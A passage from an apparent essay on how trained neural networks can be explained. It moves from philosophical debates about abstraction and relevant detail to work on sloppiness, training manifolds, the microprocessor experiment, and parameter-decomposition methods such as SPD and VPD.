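An analogous question about AI is why a thousand networks, trained from different random starting values, all learn exclusive-or. The weights of any one network would be a poor answer, because the others have different weights. A good answer would show why those differences do not matter. But a model that resembles a network only in its behaviour is much less helpful for explaining how that particular network came to make a certain mistake than for explaining why all thousand make it. Critics of Batterman and Rice also doubt that showing details to be irrelevant is what makes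 a model explanatory. They think a model may explain something before anyone has shown why the omitted details do not matter.

### All the relevant details

Philosophers who think that explaining something means describing its mechanism, its organised parts and how they interact, might seem the most likely to oppose Putnam, but they need not disagree with him about leaving out detail. Critics have often read them as wanting every detail, a reading that Carl Craver and David Kaplan reject. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) restates their position that a model of a mechanism has to reveal *some* of what goes on inside, but not everything, and does not always get better as it includes more. Craver and Kaplan want more *relevant* details, so they could leave the molecules out of an explanation of the peg.

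Siegel and Craver do object to explanations that merely redescribe what they are supposed to explain, as when Molière's doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. They apply this objection to models that list a mechanism's inputs and outputs without describing what happens inside it, which they call *phenomenal models*. Whether a model is phenomenal depends on the question it is used to answer. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why it popped, because the heating made the gas expand. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the fact in mathematical form, and a good answer would mention molecules.

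The description "it computes exclusive-or" is much like the gas law. It can help explain why the lamp display in the hall came on when somebody flipped a switch, but as an answer to how the network returns 1 for (0, 1), it is a phenomenal model. This also matters for conditional irrelevance. If U is the function the network computes, then once U is fixed, changing the weights can't alter the answers, because different answers would mean a different function. Woodward requires causes to be distinct from their effects, which probably rules out this choice of U. But the case shows that finding a U that makes the weights irrelevant isn't enough, because a U too close to the behaviour itself explains nothing.

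By extension, Craver and Kaplan's view would support citing the hidden units, what each responds to, and how the output combines them. It would also support citing weights where differences in them affect how the parts work together. An explanation could therefore include many parameters, but the view gives no reason to list all of them.

### Too detailed or nearly empty

Laura Franklin-Hall doubts that Woodward's approach can favour high-level explanations. If an explanation is better the more questions it answers about how things could have gone differently, then more detailed explanations should be better, because they include more of the factors the outcome depends on. Proportionality was supposed to correct this, but she argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014) that it either fails to choose between levels or favours explanations so high-level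 that they are almost vacuous.

She criticises an earlier definition of Woodward's, which required an explanation to give accurate information about when the effect would and would not occur, and to draw no distinctions that make no difference to the effect. For example, one explanation of why a car crashed on a bend might cite a speed of 50 mph as opposed to 20, and another a speed above 30 mph as opposed to 30 or less. In each, one alternative leads to a crash and the other does not, so both meet the requirement. In the same way, "the target was scarlet rather than cyan" is as good as "the target was red rather than not red". The definition therefore does not favour the more general explanation.

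Requiring the alternatives to cover all the possibilities would fill the gap in "scarlet rather than cyan", which omits green and crimson, but it can also favor uninformative explanations. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it or offers it food. Then the most complete explanation of why it pecked is that it saw a red target *or* someone tickled it *or* someone offered it food. This covers every case but gives little information about what happened. Franklin-Hall thinks the underlying problem is that Woodward lets almost anything count as a variable, and that every theory of causal explanation needs some account of which variables are good ones.

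Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that she has misunderstood what an explanation should cover. The aim is to identify changes that would have prevented the outcome, so a good explanation should cite the factor that someone could have changed and describe fully how the outcome depends on that factor. "Red" does both. "Scarlet rather than cyan" picks out the right factor but describes the dependence incompletely. The long "or" statement leaves unclear whether changing the target, stopping the tickling or taking away the food would have prevented the pecking. Blanchard limits this account to explanations of single events. If the question is why pigeons peck in general, he thinks a list of all the causes is a good answer.

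The reply seems to work for pigeons, where everyone already agrees that colour and tickling are separate factors. Franklin-Hall's complaint is more pressing for networks. "The outgoing weight of h1 was 1 rather than 0.5" is a true explanation of why the output for (0, 1) was 1 rather than 0.5, and the definition she criticises does not rule it out. At the other extreme, "the network was in one of the internal states that lead to an output of 1" covers every case but is useless. Blanchard's standard favours something in between that a developer could act on, such as the learned category "foolhardy" in Zednik's imagined loan system. But it does not provide a way to find such categories among billions of weights, or guarantee that any exist.

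Woodward has since revised his definition. According to Blanchard, explanations now count as better when they represent more of the dependence, and extra distinctions no longer count against them. A table that lists every shade of colour and whether the pigeon pecks at it is now no better or worse than "red". Blanchard is not entirely convinced, since "red" is more economical. If Woodward is right, an account of a network that lists all the weights and also shows exactly which differences between them matter might have fewer readers because of its length, but it would be no worse as an explanation.

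### Omitting details to say more

Darren Bradley thinks the whole debate rests on a confusion. In his view, more information always improves an explanation, other things being equal, and leaving something out seems to help only when doing so adds information.

His argument depends on dividing an explanation into a *basis*, which is a statement of what happened, and a *link*, which is a conditional connecting it to the outcome. Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. The link "If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is more informative than "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it implies the same thing about Bob and everyone else in the hall. Leaving out Bob's name therefore improves the link, but it would make the basis less informative, since "someone coughed" leaves out who did. The best explanation combines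 the specific basis, that Bob coughed, with the general link, that the conductor is annoyed whenever anyone coughs.

This also handles the case of Sophie, the pigeon who pecks at anything red and was shown a scarlet target. We don't have to choose between red and scarlet to explain why she pecked. It also accounts for the many cases in which detail plainly helps. For example, "Socrates died because he drank hemlock" is a better explanation than "Socrates died because he drank poison."

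Bradley is more critical of terms such as "poison", which describe things by what they do. If a poison is by definition something that disturbs an organism, learning that poison made someone ill is not very informative. He contrasts this with real generalisations, such as "all substances in this chemical group are deadly", which are more informative than a claim about one substance.

On this view, a full explanation of what a network did includes the weights as part of the basis, but it also needs a link. The link could be "any network with exactly these nine parameters returns 1 for (0, 1)", which is true but about as useful as the remark about Bob. A much more informative link covers all networks whose weights have the same products, or all those that meet the inequality and the equation that remained after applying Strevens's test. Someone with a printout of the weights has a very detailed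 basis but no general link. Bradley's distinction is perhaps the best way to make sense of the complaint that developers know everything about a network but cannot explain it, without implying that their knowledge of the weights is worthless.

Some high-level explanations are suspect because they may only restate the behavior they are meant to explain. For example, "the network contains a foolhardiness detector" explains little if the detector is defined as whatever makes the network give foolhardy people high risk scores. The explanation becomes informative when someone specifies which activations make up the detector and what else changing them would affect.

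The weak point of Bradley's account is the basis. He argues that the basis should be as informative as possible, though he allows that other considerations can outweigh this. On this view, adding that Bob was wearing brown shoes should improve the explanation, but the shoes do not seem to explain anything, even slightly. It is more natural to call them extra information about the evening, and the same goes for weights that have no effect on the answer in question.

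### Which details make a difference?

These philosophers disagree less about networks than their slogans suggest. None of them requires an explanation to include parameters that make no difference to the behaviour being explained, although Bradley would count the extra information as a gain. And none has a good reason to accept a label like "exclusive-or" as an account of how a network works. They still disagree about whether a short explanation is *better* than a long one that makes the same dependences clear, or only as good. Woodward's view that the two are equally good seems the most defensible. It is enough to justify citing representations instead of weights, provided that the weights are irrelevant once the representations are fixed.

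That condition has to be tested for each network, because no philosophical argument can establish it. Putnam could rely on the fact that rigid objects keep their shape however their molecules move, and physicists can derive the behaviour of gases from a few averages. For a trained network, the test is to hold a proposed representation fixed, change the weights beneath it, and check whether the answers change. The evidence so far is mixed. The outputs of many networks barely change under most small changes to their parameters, but researchers have also found language models that break down when a single weight is set to zero.

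Woodward warns that the right higher-level variables are usually difficult to find and that in some fields they may not exist. If a network had no such variables, all of its weights would be relevant, and leaving them out would make an explanation worse.

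## Can a network with billions of parameters be described compactly?

Even a very large system can have a short description. A few numbers determine the pressure of a gas, for example, though the gas has far more molecules than any network has parameters. Physicists and biologists have a way to measure how much of a model's detail matters, and other researchers have since applied it to neural networks.

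### Stiff and sloppy combinations

The measurement starts from how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. The *Fisher information matrix* records this in a grid with one row and one column for each parameter. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) explains how to calculate the matrix when every data point has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The entry for each pair of parameters is the product of the rates at which the two parameters change a prediction, summed over all the data points.

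One example is the model f(x) = (a + b)x, measured at x = 1, 2 and 3. Raising either a or b raises the prediction by x times as much, so every entry in the matrix is 1·1 + 2·2 + 3·3 = 14.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 14 | 14 |
| b | 14 | 14 |

If a changes by δa and b by δb, the squares of the changes in the three predictions add up to

14·δa² + 28·δa·δb + 14·δb² = 14·(δa + δb)².

Raising both parameters by 0.1 changes the predictions by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the squares of these changes add up to 0.56. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 leaves the predictions unchanged. Each of the matrix's *eigenvalues* gives the squared change in the predictions per unit of squared change in the parameters along one direction. Here they are 28 for moving a and b together (0.56 divided by 0.1² + 0.1²) and 0 for moving them in opposite directions. The predictions depend only on the sum a + b, so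 the separate values of a and b are conditionally irrelevant once the sum is fixed.

Researchers call a combination of parameters *stiff* if its eigenvalue is large and *sloppy* if its eigenvalue is small. In most real models, each eigenvalue tends to be smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor, until the last are billions of times smaller than the first, though few are exactly zero. Transtrum and colleagues list models with this pattern from biochemistry, insect flight and particle accelerator design. Such a model can make good predictions even if nobody knows most of its parameters accurately, as long as the stiff combinations are right.

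The size of any nonzero eigenvalue also depends partly on the units of the parameters, while a zero eigenvalue stays zero. If we write b as 10c, the model becomes (a + 10c)x and makes the same predictions, but its eigenvalues become 1,414 and 0. Transtrum and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how widely the predictions can vary, which does not depend on those units.

### Why physics can ignore molecules

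*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) applies this method to two cases in which physicists already knew that the details stop mattering. The first is diffusion, modelled as particles hopping along a line. Seven parameters set the probabilities that a particle stays put or jumps to one of the six nearest sites in one time step. After a single step, the density of particles at each site equals one of the parameters, so all seven matter equally. After several steps, a few combinations dominate: the rate at which particles appear, their average drift, and the diffusion constant, which measures how quickly they spread. The remaining combinations affect only finer features of the distribution, such as its lopsidedness, and become harder to detect with each step.

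The second case was a 13-parameter version of the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of "spins" that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. Machta and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues first for an observer who sees every spin, then for observers who see fewer and fewer of them. Two combinations of parameters, which correspond to the temperature and the external magnetic field, stayed about as important as before, while the others became less important.

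Neither model was sloppy at its finest scale. The details became unimportant only when the observations were coarse, which fits Woodward's point that a detail's relevance depends on what needs explaining.

New observations can make details matter again. A model ax + bx² measured only at x = 1 depends only on a + b, but at x = 2 it gives 2a + 4b, so a and b matter separately. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) describes a more troublesome case in a model of how cells respond to growth factors. Fitting the model's 48 parameters to 63 data points left them uncertain by factors of 50 to a million, yet the model correctly predicted the results of new experiments. Other researchers had chosen five further experiments that should determine every parameter to within 10%.

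White and colleagues simulated those experiments using a more detailed, 70-parameter model in place of the real cell. Fitting the simpler model to the new data made its parameters more precise but its predictions worse, because the new experiments depended on details the simpler model left out. They add that when eigenvalues are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, no clear line separates the details that matter from those that don't.

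### The same rhythm from different circuits

Biology offers a case closer to neural networks. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crustaceans. The versions differed in the strengths of the connections between cells and in the cells' electrical properties. They found that very different settings could produce "virtually indistinguishable" activity. More recently, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reported a similar result in another model of the circuit. Among circuits whose cells fired in the same order with similar timing, seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of the range allowed.

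So a list of one animal's connection strengths would not explain well why the species has this rhythm. The strengths may still matter in each animal, since a weak connection may work only because something else compensates for it. Some parameters also matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that the rhythm withstands changes to the connections better than changes to the cells. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, injecting current into cells can expose differences between circuits that look identical in normal activity, much as adding 0.1 to a weight distinguished the two versions of the lamp network.

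*Models Wagging the Dog* questions whether a database of simulations can show how real nervous systems are built. This is a serious objection to a conclusion about crabs, but it matters less here because the simulated circuits are themselves networks with known parameters. They show that such networks can behave alike even when the detailed causes differ. They do not show that the circuits share a short description beyond the rhythm they produce.

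### What networks inherit from their data

Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, found sloppiness in trained image classifiers and identified the structure of the training images as a likely source. In ordinary image collections, pixels vary together, so a few patterns account for much of the variation between pictures and a very large number account for a little each. The eigenvalues of the matrix of these correlations drop sharply and then spread over an enormous range. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrices of networks trained on such images follow a similar pattern. Networks trained on unusual data without this structure did not show the pattern, and they did badly on new examples.

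Yang and colleagues studied a small network with about 0.8 million parameters and found only about 2,500 directions, or 0.3% of the total, in which changing the weights affected the training error by more than a chosen threshold. This is good evidence that many of the details hardly matter, but it does not provide the higher-level variables that would replace them. Each direction is a combination of up to 0.8 million weights, so writing out all 2,500 could take two billion numbers, whereas the drift of the hopping particles can be defined in one line as the average hop. The 2,500 directions also describe only small changes around one particular set of trained weights.

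*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) makes a related objection to relying on eigenvalues. It argues that averages over the examples in each class (all the cats, say) explain the structure of a deep network, while the eigenvalues only reflect it. If a network had to distinguish more classes than a layer has dimensions, the large eigenvalues that reveal this structure would vanish, but researchers could still measure the averages.

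*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) discusses measurements of standard datasets that found roughly ten large eigenvalues, followed by a long, steady decline and a tail of tiny ones. The paper treats whether networks use this structure as a further question. The experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the structure affects training, but they do not show which parts of it a given network relies on.

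### Many networks on one surface

Sloppiness concerns one network at a time, but Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared thousands in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks in 2,296 configurations to sort small photographs into ten classes, varying the architecture, size, training algorithm and random starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, for a total of 151,407 snapshots.

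The networks had between 0.3 million and 44 million parameters, so Mao and colleagues could not compare them weight by weight and compared their predictions instead. Each snapshot of a network assigns ten probabilities to each of 50,000 training images. Since the tenth probability follows from the other nine, a snapshot is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of these points and 50 captured 98%, by a standard measure of how well a map with fewer dimensions preserves the distances between points. If the networks had learned in unrelated ways, the points could have been scattered widely through the full space.

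The paths have to start and finish close together, because every network begins by guessing and most end up getting nearly every training image right. This does not explain why the paths are so similar in between. Networks that first learned random labels started somewhere else but soon joined the same path. On images the networks had not trained on, where different architectures end up making different mistakes, three dimensions still captured 63% and 50 captured 95%. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the training algorithm. Some snapshots lay off the surface, many of them from networks trained with Adam, a popular training algorithm.

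Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, attribute the small number of dimensions to the task. They rule out a limit on the range of predictions networks can represent, because a large enough network can learn even random labels. They worked out the mathematics for linear models, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The paths stay close to a few dimensions when the eigenvalues of the data fall quickly, when the weights to be learned are large compared with the starting weights, and when training is short. Sets of images, text and sound recordings all had quickly falling eigenvalues. The proofs do not cover deep networks, but linear models trained on the same photographs followed a similar surface, which is some reason to expect that the explanation applies to them too.

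The surface describes what networks predict. Fifty coordinates locate a network relative to other networks, but they don't identify what in a photograph made it predict "frog".

A test on language models also suggests that a network can be described compactly, though less so. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) used a Fisher matrix for activations rather than weights to predict how much small changes inside a model alter its next-word probabilities. In 99 tests on 11 models, the ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and stayed between 0.948 and 1.224.

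For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues fell roughly in proportion to 1/rank between the 2nd and the 80th. If this slow decline held exactly, the first ten of those 79 eigenvalues would make up only about half of their total, compared with 99.9% if each eigenvalue were half the previous one. Picozzi also trained networks of three designs on artificial languages and found that the language determined the pattern of sensitivity, while the design hardly affected it. So language models, too, seem to get this structure from their data, but with a long tail of directions that each matter a little.

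### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

All these simplifications depend on redundancy. Freeborn (2024), in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, argues that scientists can replace a complicated model with a simple one only if regularities in the world make much of the detail redundant. Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, for example, but far fewer curves, loops and lines may be enough to describe them. Lillicrap and Kording think that most of the information a capable network needs is not redundant in this way.

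Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, begin by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules in order of importance will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go. People have long tried to reduce the game to instruction books, largely without success. Any short list of rules leaves out many others that would still improve a player's game a lot, so there is no natural place to end the list.

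They then argue that recognising objects or using language is more like Go. In their view, understanding a system requires a compact description of it. But a description that could do the system's job would have to contain what the system knows, and most of that is arbitrary facts about the world. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, are often in the hands of children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. None of this follows from anything more general. People know about roughly 30,000 categories of objects and many such facts about each. On this argument, no compact description could do the system's job.

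Attempts to shrink networks gave some support to the view that they cannot be described compactly. At the time, engineers could not readily reduce networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier for people to understand.

Lillicrap and Kording also reject the comparison with a gas, in their case for brains. They argue that atoms of a gas are all the same, can trade places and keep the effects of past events only briefly, while each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of events going back to birth. Much the same is true of a network's weights. Swapping two molecules leaves a gas's pressure unchanged, but swapping the two output weights of the lamp network, 1 and −2, changes its answer to (0, 1) from 1 to −2. Weights are also useful because they retain the effects of examples from much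 earlier in training.

They conclude that people *can* understand the recipe: the architecture, the measure of error, the learning rule and the training procedure. It fits into fewer than 100 lines of code. Someone who knows the recipe can adapt it to new tasks, whereas someone with only the trained weights can do little except run the network on its existing task. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how brains develop and learn.

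The findings about sloppiness do not refute this. A network with 2,500 important directions is much simpler than one with 0.8 million, but still far more complex than three rules. The weaker step is the assumption that a description has to do everything the system does. Nobody can shorten the entries in a telephone directory, but "the names are in alphabetical order, each followed by a number" explains how a caller finds any of them. A network might likewise store thousands of arbitrary facts in a uniform way, and an explanation of one answer would need only that format and the relevant facts. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this when they say that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, and that a simplified model of a brain could still be useful for prediction.

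The recipe also leaves out a great deal. Suppose a bank uses the same code to train two loan systems on records from different cities, and only one of them discriminates against people born abroad. Both systems have the same recipe, so it can't explain the difference. An explanation would at least have to include the records, which Lillicrap and Kording admit nobody can take in as a whole.

### A mechanics of learning

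Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are much more hopeful about short descriptions, though of a different thing. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they propose a science called *learning mechanics*, modelled on the physics of motion and of large numbers of particles. It would predict aggregate quantities, such as a network's error on new data or statistics of its weights, without trying to account for every weight. They compare a theory that described everything to a map as large as the world.

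They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom. Other networks become simpler as their width or depth approaches infinity. Simple formulas fit many measurements. Scaling laws, for example, relate a network's performance to its size and the amount of training. Theorists have separated the effects of some training settings, such as the step size, from everything else. Finally, different networks often behave alike, as those on Mao and colleagues' shared surface do.

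Simon and colleagues write that the main obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", since researchers can record every weight, activation and update. But by Humphreys's definition, a network could be opaque because it is complex, since complexity may keep people from knowing the relevant elements. Still, these researchers have an advantage over those in most sciences, who have to guess the equations that govern their subject.

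The proposal answers part of Lillicrap and Kording's objection to the gas analogy. Individual weights may be unique and still follow simple laws on average, just as insurers can predict the number of accidents in a city without knowing the drivers. The analogy is still incomplete, because people wanted to explain the gas's pressure but only sometimes want to explain a network's average error. Simon and colleagues expect *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the internal workings of particular trained networks, to explain the rest. Within the study of deep learning, they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. They also concede that theory still plays little part in engineers' daily work.

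### Is the recipe itself understood?

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, doubt that having access to the recipe means understanding it. They study *learning opacity*, which is close to Boge's opacity about how a network learns, and attribute it to three features that training shares with complex natural systems.

One obstacle to a compact description is sensitivity to starting conditions. A formula that biologists use for population growth illustrates this. Each generation's size is 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous generation's size. Starting from 0.51, the formula gives about 0.53 after ten generations, while starting from 0.52 gives about 0.996. In neural networks, the method for choosing the random starting weights can decide whether training succeeds at all, and for one type of network it changed the error on new examples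 by up to 12%.

The second feature is feedback. Each update to a weight can depend on the current values of all the other weights, and then affects how they change. This makes it very hard to derive a useful formula for how the weights of a realistic network will develop, so researchers mostly have to run experiments and generalise from the results. The third feature is sensitivity to the training data, including the order of the examples. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which an imperceptible change to one training image reversed a classifier's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

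Since training could not work as it does without these features, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. This goes further than their argument allows, because people can understand a sensitive system at a coarser scale even if these features can't be removed. Their own example of feedback is a model of predators and prey, which describes how the two populations rise and fall together even though no one can follow every hunt. They accept this point and suggest that finding the right coarse description of training might be promising, which is close to what Simon and colleagues propose.

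The evidence on starting conditions also looks less discouraging when one separates the method of choosing the starting weights from the exact values it produces. Stein and Raidl's examples concern different methods, and they say that the exact values usually matter less. Mao and colleagues found that networks started from different random values by the same method made very similar predictions throughout training. A physicist of learning could reasonably hope for laws that depend on the method but not on the exact starting values.

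Such laws would still not explain the 16 reversed answers. The two classifiers shared a recipe and almost all their data, so any law that covers both will leave out what made them disagree. To explain why one of them misclassified a particular image, someone would have to trace the effect of the altered training image or find a difference between the trained networks, and the most obvious place to look is their weights.

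## What does an account built from the parameters explain?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that a full list of a network's weights, together with the input, explains the network's answer, however long the list is. Their *indefeasibility thesis* holds that making an explanation more complex does not make the thing it explains less explainable.

The main model of explanation here is the philosopher Carl Hempel's, in which we explain an event by deducing it from at least one general law and some facts about the case. For example, a steel bearing moves across a table because magnets attract steel (the law) and someone has brought a magnet close (the fact). Replacing that law with several detailed ones about forces and friction makes the deduction harder to follow, but it is still a deduction.

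Erasmus and colleagues apply this to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. In a hospital trial, its classifications matched the experts' assessments 90% of the time. They would explain one of its classifications by deducing it from all the weights and connections, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the system picks the most probable class.

They admit that hardly anyone would understand this explanation, but they think people who call networks unexplainable confuse explanation with understanding. They reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

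### Trivial or false?

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever caused the output, known or unknown, since every output has causes. He thinks it is false if it means that someone can always write down a true account of those causes.

One of his reasons is that Hempel required laws to be general, while a list of weights describes one particular object. This is correct, but Erasmus and colleagues could easily repair their example by using the rules of the calculation as the general premises, such as the rule that each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function. The weights would then be facts of the case, like the pixel values, and the classification would still follow.

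Páez also claims, much less convincingly, that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings would give equally accurate predictions. Predictions alone do not reveal the weights, as the rescaled lamp network showed, but anyone who has the file can look them up. The argument works only for outsiders who can send inputs to a company's system and see nothing but the outputs.

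Páez's last objection is that a network contains no real causes, because talk of signals passing between units is only a figure of speech for arithmetic. On Woodward's account, though, a weight is a cause if changing it would change the output, as it often would. Páez himself suggests that a theory like Woodward's would suit networks better than the ones Erasmus and colleagues chose.

Prasetya (2022) finds their strategy convincing for the four theories of explanation they considered, but not for a fifth, according to which explaining means bringing many phenomena under a few common patterns. A list of one network's weights does very little of that. Erasmus and Brunet have also defended the thesis against this objection.

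The thesis seems defensible if it claims only that the full calculation is a true explanation of one output. But having that calculation does not help a developer who wants to know what to change. Páez proposes a more useful standard, by which people understand a system to the extent that they can use what they know about it, for example to repair it or to predict what would happen if something were different. A list of weights alone does badly by this standard, but an account built from the weights might do better.

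### A chip without secrets

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much one can learn from complete access to a system's smallest parts. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which is almost identical to the one in an early Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. Their reconstruction was accurate enough to run original Atari games in simulation.

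Jonas and Kording then studied the chip as neuroscientists study brains. In one experiment they damaged it by forcing each transistor, one at a time, to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

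The chip's transistors help carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that all sorts of programs use. None is specific to Donkey Kong, though someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some are. We learn little about a transistor's job from whether a particular game fails without it, and the result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game.

Other methods did not do much better. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, none of which had a direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but identifying them doesn't explain how the chip computes anything.

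Engineers have a much better explanation. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses it to control a few small stores of numbers, called registers, and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

This explanation rarely mentions individual transistors, but it is still about them, because each module is a group of transistors in an area of the chip that engineers can point to. The experiment is therefore evidence against listing parts or damaging them one at a time to see what breaks, but not against explanations that group the parts correctly. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, or had known to look for adders.

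Nobody designs a trained network in modules, so there may be no engineer's diagram to recover. To explain the network from its weights, researchers need a way to find groups of weights without knowing beforehand what each group does.

### Why not model the activations?

Many researchers look for patterns in a network's activations instead. One of their tools is the *transcoder*, a second network that imitates one layer of the first but has more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, think such tools miss something because reading a model's activations "doesn't immediately explain the computations that gave rise to them", as Goodfire put it in a summary of their work. The weights and the non-linear functions together compute the activations.

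A transcoder also replaces the layer with a different function. Because it has more units, it can do calculations that the layer can't, so it might produce nearly the same output by quite different steps.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found some evidence that this happens. They trained transcoders to replace four layers of a small language model. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on the output of the transcoders before them, including any errors. Exact copies of the layers would do equally well with either input. The transcoders trained on the original activations increased the model's prediction error by as little as 0.18 when tested on those activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when tested on one another's output. Those trained on one another's output failed when tested on the original activations, apparently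 because they had learned to correct earlier transcoders' mistakes, which the original layers don't do.

The researchers' own method, which works on the weights, increased the error by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition. But the best transcoders beat it when tested the way they were trained, and transcoders trained one layer at a time were less fragile than the others. So a transcoder's accuracy does not guarantee that it works like the layer it imitates, though the experiment doesn't show that every transcoder has this problem.

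### Three attempts at taking weights apart

The alternative is *parameter decomposition*, which divides a network's weights into parts that do different jobs. *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025) is an interview with one of its inventors about the first version, APD. APD divided a network into components, each as large as the whole network. For every input, it estimated which few components mattered most and trained those to reproduce the output without the rest.

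*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes the drawbacks of Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Storing a hundred components took a hundred times as much memory as storing the network. Researchers had to choose in advance how many components an input would need, and APD found the right components in toy networks only within a narrow range of settings. Its estimates of which components mattered were often poor.

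SPD, their replacement for APD, uses much smaller pieces and tests whether a piece matters by removing it. It found the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that had been too hard for APD. VPD, the 2026 method, adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals. Bushnaq and colleagues used it on a complete language model.

### Pieces that read and write

The weights between two layers form a grid, or matrix. This is the one between the inputs and the hidden units of the lamp network:

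| | from x1 | from x2 |
|---|---|---|
| to h1 | 1 | 1 |
| to h2 | 1 | 1 |

Together, the four weights add x1 and x2, which gives the number of switches that are up, and send this number to both hidden units. A matrix that works like this has *rank one*. Its read direction is a list of weights that combines all the inputs into a single number, and its write direction sets how much of that number each output receives.

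Most matrices in real networks are more complicated, but we can write each one as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each of the larger matrices in Bushnaq and colleagues' model has 768 × 3,072 weights, or about 2.4 million. We need only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to describe one piece.

There are infinitely many ways to divide a matrix into pieces, and most are useless. VPD starts with random pieces and adjusts them to meet several requirements. The first is that they add up to the original weights. A small difference usually remains, which the researchers keep as a leftover piece and try to minimize.

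### Which pieces does an answer need?

Another requirement is that the network should need only a few pieces for each answer. The lamp network outputs h1 − 2·h2. Piece A is the weight of 1 on h1, and piece B is the weight of −2 on h2.

| x1 | x2 | A adds | B adds | Output | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
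| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

When one switch is up, the network needs A but not B. In the last row, the network returns 0 only because A and B cancel each other out. Removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both leaves it at 0, so a test that removed them together would suggest that neither matters. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count pieces as unimportant only if removing them in any combination, completely or partly, leaves the output unchanged.

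It would take far too long to try every combination in a model with thousands of pieces. Instead, they train a second network to predict how important each piece is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. (A position holds one token, which is a word or part of a word.) The prediction sets a lower limit on how far the piece can be turned down:

- A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength.
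- A piece with an importance of 0.3 can have any strength from 0.3 to 1.
- A piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.

In each of many training steps, the program runs the original model on some text, then runs it again with the pieces turned down within these limits. It then adjusts the pieces and the second network to bring the two sets of predictions closer together.

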